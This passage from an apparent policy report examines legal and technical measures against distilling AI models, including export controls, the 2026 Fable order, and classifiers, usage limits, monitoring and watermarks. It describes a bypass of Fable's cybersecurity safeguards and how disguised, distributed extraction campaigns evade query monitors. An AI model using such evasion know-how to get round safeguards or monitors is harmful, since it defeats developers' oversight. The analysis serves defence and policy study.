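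In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Seagate made the drives abroad but, according to BIS, used equipment that depended on American technology. BIS did not have to prove that the sales had cost anyone money, whereas proving a loss would be one of the hardest parts of a contract claim over distillation.

But the government keeps any penalties, and a developer can't sue a rival for violating the regulations or stop officials from ignoring a violation or relaxing a rule. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents to China.

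BIS may find it as hard as a private plaintiff would to collect money from a company in China. But it can put the company on the Entity List, and then suppliers everywhere generally need a licence to send the company American goods. An AI developer that bans a customer can cut off only its own service.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The regulations used to include a control specifically for AI models. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to any country. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second without pause, would take nearly four months to do that many.

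BIS worried that a hostile state could use such a model for cyberattacks or weapons development. Weights were a particular concern because a thief could immediately send copies anywhere in the world. The rule had an exception for companies from 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met certain conditions.

The control did not apply to open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open models improved. BIS imposed "no new restrictions" on access through apps and APIs, because it wanted people around the world to keep using American models. The rule therefore would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from collecting Claude's answers. It restricted copying the weights, which Anthropic has not accused the laboratories of doing.

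Companies never had to comply with the weights control. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The classification for model weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

Closed weights made in the United States are probably still subject to the regulations as unlisted items, so Anthropic could probably store Claude's weights on a server in France without a licence. It would need one to send them to a company on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu to that list in January 2025, and SenseTime has been on it since 2019.

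### The order against Fable and Mythos

The government went much further on 12 June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on his letter to the company, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

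Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. The company considered the problem minor and said other public models could find the same software flaws. The order was apparently unrelated to distillation.

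The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that often accompanies a new rule. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

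Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In his letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that a licence "is no longer required" for either model. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

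No contract could have had this effect. Customers who had broken no promise lost a service they had paid for, and the government did not have to prove a loss or ask a judge for an injunction. The order also shows how hard it is to restrict only the intended people, because Americans lost access too.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legality is far from clear. For years BIS held that a foreigner who used software on an American server had not received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that this position assumed users could not download the software or receive any of its code.

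*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers and access to it. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use an API. A control on weights would therefore mainly restrict Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem.

The government's case for restricting access inside the United States depends on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot releases either, because its users see only answers. The essay compares a closed model to a program's object code. The regulations don't count giving someone object code as a deemed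 export, even though people can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a laboratory can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. The essay's response is that BIS has said since 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. That is a good response for ordinary users, who will never distil a model, but a less complete one for a laboratory that has already collected millions of answers. Even that laboratory, though, has trained a different model and doesn't have Claude's weights.

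A model's individual answers could sometimes be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes. An answer with detailed instructions for making a controlled missile part might need a licence. But distillers mostly want answers about mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and a worked solution to an algebra problem would not need one.

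The House has also acted as though BIS needs more authority. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June, when Mayer Brown described it as evidence that the existing statute doesn't give BIS that power.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether it was lawful. House members had also asked Commerce, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether it meant to send similar letters to other developers. Until a court or Congress settles whether such orders are lawful, any developer could receive one.

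| What a foreign company obtains | US export rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closed weights | No dedicated control; licence needed for some countries, uses and listed companies |
| Published weights | Generally outside the regulations |
| Use of a model through an API | Traditionally not an export, but Commerce treated it as one in June 2026 |
| A model's answers | Possibly controlled if they contain information needed for a controlled item |
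| Large amounts of computing power | Data centres' chips may need a licence if they serve Chinese-owned companies |

### The exclusion for published material

The regulations generally don't apply to published technology and software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, material counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes material made available through libraries, open conferences or subscriptions available to anyone. The exceptions include some encryption software.

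In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its general practice is not to control the export of open weights. Someone who downloads Llama in Texas can therefore normally send the same file to a friend in Shanghai without a licence. If that person trains the model further and doesn't publish the new weights, sending them abroad could require a licence.

The words "without restrictions" create a problem for developers that publish weights but attach conditions. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence, and it gives European companies no rights in the multimodal versions. An official seeking to control Llama could argue that these are restrictions on dissemination and that the weights were never "published" in the legal sense. BIS's practice suggests that it doesn't read the exclusion so strictly. But a developer that adds more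 contractual restrictions to keep its model from spreading strengthens the argument that export controls apply.

EU law is slightly clearer. Its export rules for civilian technology with military uses have a similar exclusion for material in the public domain, and they specify that copyright restrictions don't remove material from the public domain. They have no such provision for restrictions based only on a contract, as Llama's may be if nobody has copyright in weights.

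The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the US exclusion for Fable because so many people had access to it. This seems optimistic, since Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the program, and its terms exclude users in China and restrict what customers may do with the model's answers.

Removing the exclusion would not bring back weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes the stronger claim that export controls need physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by such things as serial numbers. The June order partly answers this claim, since Anthropic's servers were an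 effective chokepoint for a model that existed only there, but copied weights and saved answers have no such chokepoint.

US rules also do little to restrict weights that Chinese developers publish. Even if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, that alone would not make it an American item. The government could argue that Kimi contains controlled American technology, but most of those answers probably weren't controlled.

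### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

An interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS can still revise it after the comment period ends in January 2027. The rule addresses a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre, because BIS did not regard renting computing power as an export.

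According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several linked buildings.

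The rule also binds people who had no part in the original sale. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later sells the business to someone who wants to rent the chips to a Chinese laboratory, the transfer can require a licence. An ordinary sales contract would not bind the new owner unless they had accepted it. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

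The November rule governs computing power and doesn't make a model's answers a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as covering remote access to chips and servers. The rule leaves the legal position of a laboratory that collects Claude's answers through false accounts largely unchanged.

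The rule could still make those answers less useful, because a laboratory needs computing power to train on them, but the effect depends on the size of the training job. *s1* improved a model's mathematics by training it on 1,000 worked solutions, which took only 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Renting out that much computing power would not bring a data centre near the threshold. The rule could be a greater obstacle to building the capable model that such a project starts from, because that takes thousands of chips.

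### Smuggling and the cost to exporters

Smugglers can get around chip controls, and the profits are large. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used false paperwork to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them to China. Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries, according to reports that BIS cited in its 2025 rule. BIS requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Anthropic similarly excludes such companies wherever they operate, so both have to find out who really owns the buyer.

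Chips are at least easier to intercept than text. A million chatbot answers fit on a memory stick, while a shipment of servers weighs tonnes and passes through customs, and somebody has to supply the electricity to run them.

Honest companies bear much of the burden of these controls. The November rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. Data-centre operators have to trace their customers' ownership and work out whether their sites count as linked. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for all tools that might send requests to the two models and to check which foreign employees could use each one. A company could have a problem because its sales-call software had automatically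 switched to Fable.

Strict controls may also help foreign competitors. A customer in Brazil who can't be sure of keeping access to an American model can download a Chinese one, which the Commerce Department can't shut off. Supporters of the controls would answer that keeping a dangerous hacking tool from a hostile army matters more than losing a few customers. That is a good argument for restricting particular models and users, but the June order applied to every foreigner.

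### First Amendment objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to require permission before people speak or publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new decision. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

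Weights are harder to call speech because people can't read them, so they arguably express nothing to a reader. The same argument makes copyright in weights doubtful. A developer could answer that publishing weights lets other researchers examine and discuss a model, and that the model's answers are readable text. Legion LegalTech made a related argument in its lawsuit, claiming that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some government controls.

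Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. These might resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film. By contrast, the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court, and the June order applied "until further notice".

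Private contracts mostly avoid this problem, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not companies. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a lawsuit for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. A developer can therefore ask a customer to promise not to publish a model's answers, even where a law against publishing them would be unconstitutional.

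### Bills and executive action against distillation

No federal statute yet deals specifically with distillation. The most ambitious proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article reported in July that the House had passed the bill. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it.

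A smaller bipartisan bill that appeared in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology produce guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance might help developers detect false accounts, but it would carry no penalties. No vote on the bill has been reported.

The White House has acted without Congress, though so far mostly through statements. Huxiu reports that the White House issued a memorandum describing foreign distillation as a national security threat. A memorandum can set agencies' priorities, but it can't by itself make distillation unlawful.

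Hansen also wants the government to put Chinese laboratories implicated in distillation on the Entity List, which needs no new law. Listing them probably wouldn't stop them from collecting answers, since Zhipu had been on the list for well over a year when it ran the campaign that Anthropic reported. It would make it harder for them to buy American chips, which may matter more to them than losing some accounts. But if using a model through an API isn't an export, the list doesn't directly forbid an American developer to answer a listed company's questions.

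As Huxiu notes, a law against distillation would also have to distinguish theft from legitimate research and development. The obvious test is whether the developer gave permission, which courts would probably judge by its terms of service. Breaking those terms could then lead to government sanctions, even if a court would not have enforced them as a contract. Unless Congress defined improper distillation itself, it would in effect let each company decide what its competitors may learn from.

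### Promises in export licences

Export controls often depend on contracts and written promises. BIS can't inspect every data centre, so it makes permission conditional on what buyers promise to do. Under the 2025 rule, a buyer in a friendly country who wanted chips without a licence had to certify, among other things, that it would not pass them to companies from other countries without permission. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

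BIS removed that exception in November 2026, but the 2026 policy on H200 sales to China works similarly. The Federal Register text requires the Chinese recipient to have rigorous procedures for checking its customers and preventing unauthorised remote access. The American exporter has to rely largely on the recipient to follow them.

The November rule gives suppliers another reason to ask for promises, because whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows about a data centre's customers. A careful supplier will want the operator to state who those customers are, report any change in ownership, and agree not to exceed the threshold for Chinese-owned companies. If the operator breaks these promises, the supplier can stop deliveries and sue. The promises don't bind the operator's customers, but the regulations can apply to whoever moves the chips next.

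Lying in a certificate required under the regulations is a separate violation, which gives the promise much more force than a term in a chatbot's user agreement. The promise may still be false, and the supplier can't just file the certificate and stop asking questions, because BIS treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If a newly formed Singapore company with no other business orders 5,000 chips and wants them sent to a freight forwarder, its signed assurance that no Chinese company is involved may give the supplier no protection.

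## Technical access controls

A signed assurance about who is using a model may be false, and courts and export agencies usually get involved only after the damage is done. A technical access control can block a request before the customer gets an answer, whatever the customer promised and without a judge's approval. But the system has to decide within seconds, with little information about the person asking, so it will also turn away some honest customers.

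### Keeping weights on secured servers

The most basic control is to withhold the weights and give customers only the model's answers. Inside the company, the developer can encrypt the weights, give few employees access to them, and limit how much data the servers holding them can send out. The data limit works because weights are large. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the servers can send out ten gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to copy them, and somebody would probably notice.

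A model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A million answers of four kilobytes each total four gigabytes, and the developer has to send them out because customers are paying for them. Securing the weights therefore slows leaks and theft but not distillation, since a distiller never sees the weights, as Variant points out.

Technical access controls also prevent honest users from running the model themselves. A hospital has to send its records to someone else's computers or do without the model, and outside researchers can't examine how it works. Customers lose the model whenever the developer switches it off, as everyone using Fable did in June 2026.

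### Identity checks and approved customers

A developer can ask for identity documents or proof that a company exists before opening an account or raising its limits. This slows unauthorised use of the service and distillation that depends on it. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people exploited most often to set up false accounts. The extra checks therefore fall on students and new companies, who may have the least paperwork.

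Checking each account separately isn't enough if a banned customer can open another one. Didit, which sells identity checks, argues in *The Hydra Account Problem* that developers should work out who is behind an account and apply a ban to everything connected to that person. The advice is sensible, although Didit would profit from it. But it makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because the customer could lose every account at once.

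A stricter method is to give access only to approved customers. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

A list of approved customers also makes a contract easier to enforce, because the developer knows each one and can negotiate with it. But honest people who weren't on the list, such as the security staff of a small company, had no access to Mythos Preview.

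### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Two months later Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards.

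The substitution seems to work when the classifiers catch a request. Anthropic reports in the system card describing its tests of Fable that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Someone who tries to distil Fable and triggers the distillation classifier also gets answers from the older model.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable than at any earlier launch. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. A biologist would have noticed them constantly, because at launch Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus.

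The safeguards also made Fable harder to test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic had started keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days.

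Supporters of the safeguards compare them with what users would otherwise have had. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that without Fable, users would have had Opus for every request instead of for 5 per cent of them, and would not have had Mythos. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* similarly says that starting with a very broad classifier let people use the model while the company worked on a narrower one. This argument is good for most customers but weak for biologists.

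Determined users have got past such checks. After Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Fable also gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. This comes close to enforcing a competing-use ban automatically. But a classifier can't easily tell whether the person asking works for a rival, so a student learning how training works may get worse answers too.

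### Usage limits and detection of bulk collection

Usage limits make bulk collection slower or force a distiller to use more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day, a distiller who wants a million answers in 30 days needs 34 accounts. With a limit of 100, they need 334, which are harder to manage and probably easier to notice. But a business that runs its help desk on the model needs more than 100 requests a day, so developers also look for suspicious patterns in the traffic.

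The individual prompts used for distillation may look harmless. Anthropic says it recognises distillation when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A developer therefore has to compare accounts to detect it.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the independent researcher Khilar (2026) measured how well model extraction can be detected from users' questions alone. Khilar added simulated extraction campaigns to real ChatGPT conversations, using 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 questions a week. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A method that looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual when taken together caught 86 to 100 per cent of the undisguised campaigns in a final test on 17 weeks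 of new data, with false alarms in about 2 per cent of cases.

Disguised campaigns often evaded detection, but their answers were much less useful for training. A student model trained on answers from campaigns that evaded every detector improved at most 42 per cent as much as it did when trained on answers from an easily detected campaign. This result comes from one very small model and one mathematics test, so disguise could reduce the gains by quite a different amount for a large laboratory.

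The test was also easier than a developer's real task, because the added accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of each sample. When their share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. A large developer with 100,000 active accounts would be looking for 50 of them, or 0.05 per cent of the total.

Didit's post cites a more encouraging result by Liu, Guo and Dong, whose method detected every batch of traffic that came entirely from attackers and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary queries. Khilar tried the same general method on mixed traffic, where it caught a campaign of mathematics questions in 60 per cent of weeks and raised false alarms in 11.6 per cent. A distiller's traffic is apparently much easier to recognise when it isn't mixed with other users' traffic.

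Honest testing also causes false alarms. When Khilar simulated groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the monitor flagged them in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. Anthropic told OpenAI that it would still allow benchmarking of Claude, so a developer that banned accounts on the monitor's flags alone might punish conduct it permits.

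Once a developer has identified a few accounts in a campaign, the timing of requests can help it find the rest. Khilar's second paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), used only the times at which each request arrived and its answer finished, ignoring what the accounts asked. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the other accounts within 20 minutes. For several common kinds of software, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

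Timing shows that accounts share software, but not what they use it for. A company that spreads its own work over several accounts looks exactly like a campaign. If $c$ campaigns and $b$ honest groups share software in this way, and the detector finds them all, the proportion of alarms that point to a campaign is

$$\frac{c}{c+b}.$$

If there are ten honest groups for every campaign, one alarm in eleven identifies a campaign. Khilar therefore recommends using timing only to follow up another alarm, and having a person review the result.

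Usage limits and detection work better together. In Khilar's simulations, a campaign that hid from the timing detectors lost about 40 per cent of its speed when each account had a tight quota and the campaign could run only a few requests at once. With loose quotas, it lost almost nothing.

Khilar also quotes a provider's report that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts in under two hours and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a developer with a million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 1,000. Actual error rates are hard to find. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700, or 3 per cent. These figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because Anthropic reviewed its own decisions and some wrongly banned users probably never appealed.

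### Withholding or rewriting a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is excellent material for training other models, so a developer may show customers only a summary or the final answer. Hiding the reasoning slows distillation without blocking anyone's account, but honest users can no longer follow the steps and spot mistakes.

*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting outputs and found most of them ineffective even against simple distillation. Paraphrasing the answers gave no meaningful protection. Deliberately corrupting some of the data mainly made the student model worse at conversation. Only removing the reasoning from the outputs substantially harmed the student, and the harm was limited to its reasoning ability.

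Hiding the reasoning may not fully protect it either. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) examined the limits of this defence to encourage stronger ones.

A different approach is to show the reasoning but rewrite it so that a student model learns poorly from it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite a teacher model's solutions while keeping the final answers correct. They tried many versions of the rewriting instructions and kept those that most impaired test students. The rewriting cut student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, and left it below 20 per cent on two sets of mathematics problems.

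This doesn't necessarily contradict *DistillGuard*. An ordinary paraphrase keeps whatever made the solution useful, whereas Ma and colleagues chose instructions meant to remove it. Their teacher became more accurate because the second model corrected some of its mistakes, but the second model was much larger than the teacher. A developer protecting its best model would have no stronger model to use, and would have to pay for the extra processing.

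Ma and colleagues' student models were also small, with at most three billion weights, and the experiments covered only training on written solutions. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and rewriting Claude's reasoning might not affect that use.

Rewriting a model's reasoning could also hurt customers who have permission to train on it. OpenAI's May 2025 business terms, for example, allow customers to train in-house classifiers on model outputs. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) suggests giving authorised users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version. A contract could determine who is authorised, but the developer would still need to verify which customer was making each request.

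### Marking outputs

A developer can also mark its model's outputs so that it can later recognise a student model trained on them. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green words. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that a student trained on this text picks up a weaker form of the same preference.

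Suppose half of all words would be green by chance. If a student writes $n$ words and $G$ of them are green, the developer can calculate

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2},$$

which measures how far the result is from chance. If the student chooses green words 51 per cent of the time, a sample of 1,000 words gives a $z$ of about 0.6, which proves nothing. A sample of 100,000 words gives about 6.3, which would happen by luck less than once in a billion tries if the choices were independent. A faint mark can therefore be strong evidence, but only with a lot of text.

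*TextSeal* (2026) describes a more sensitive test for a different mark. The researchers trained a student model on 5,000 marked solutions to mathematics problems. They fed those solutions back into the student and checked whether its predictions favoured the same words as the mark's key. A developer testing a rival's model this way would need records of the answers the developer had supplied and access to the model's word predictions, which is easy to get if the rival publishes the weights.

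Marking the solutions did not make them less useful for training. The *TextSeal* student models improved by 10 to 15 per cent on a standard mathematics test whether or not their training data carried the mark. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that a mark can support a legal claim but doesn't prevent distillation.

Ma and colleagues used a different kind of mark. They inserted an arbitrary association between two phrases into 10 per cent of the teacher's solutions, then asked the student about the first phrase to see whether it produced the second. The table shows how often they found the mark in 100 trials.

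| Student | Found with 5 questions | Found with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The newer mark's low false-alarm rates matter as much as its detections. An older method that replaced words with synonyms also detected its mark in nearly every distilled student, but with 20 questions it falsely detected the mark in 99 to 100 per cent of models that had never seen the marked text, so a court should give such a result no weight. The newer mark's drawback is that honest users would also see an arbitrary association in some of the answers they read.

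Claude's text now carries a mark, but Anthropic adopted it for another purpose, to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to label AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would serve equally well, the model chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding words instead of a random number. Readers can't see any difference, and Anthropic's tests found no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers current Claude models and many older ones, and selected organisations can use a detector.

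The Claude mark would be weak evidence of distillation. It is sparse in code and other text where only one word is right, and distillers particularly want code and mathematics. It also can't identify a customer. A rival whose model showed traces of the mark could reply that the model was trained on web pages that contained Claude's writing.

A developer could address this by putting a distinct mark in the text it sends to suspected accounts. If the rival's model later showed that mark, the evidence would point to those accounts. But the developer would also be putting traceable text into the documents of customers it only suspected.

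A watermark can cause problems for honest users even if it identifies nobody. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI watermark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but confirms that translations carry it.

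### Using technology and contracts together

Technical controls can strengthen a developer's legal position. Closing a user's account and giving clear notice shows that the developer withdrew permission, which helps with a claim under computer misuse law if the user returns. Variant expects American laboratories to invest heavily in barriers partly for this reason.

A developer can use logs to prove a breach because they record which account asked which questions and when. If a court orders a rival to produce its training data, the developer can compare the logs with that data. But the developer has to keep the logs long enough. Anthropic keeps logs for its strongest models for 30 days and promises to delete them after that in almost all cases, while a rival might release a distilled model six months later. The best evidence could be gone by then unless Anthropic had noticed the distillation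 and preserved the records.

Anthropic also promises to use those logs only for safety purposes, so a defendant could object to their use in a suit over lost sales. Keeping the logs longer and permitting broader uses would help Anthropic in court but reduce honest customers' privacy.

Contracts, in turn, support technical controls. Competing-use bans and access terms give the developer grounds to close an account. Terms can also give the developer the right to monitor traffic, ask for proof of identity and send some requests to a weaker model.

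That last right matters most when customers can't see what the developer has done. Someone who pays for a model's full reasoning and secretly receives a version meant to be useless for training could complain that they didn't get what they paid for. Anthropic avoids much of this problem with Fable by telling users when Opus has answered. But distillers who see the notice also learn that the classifier has caught their request.
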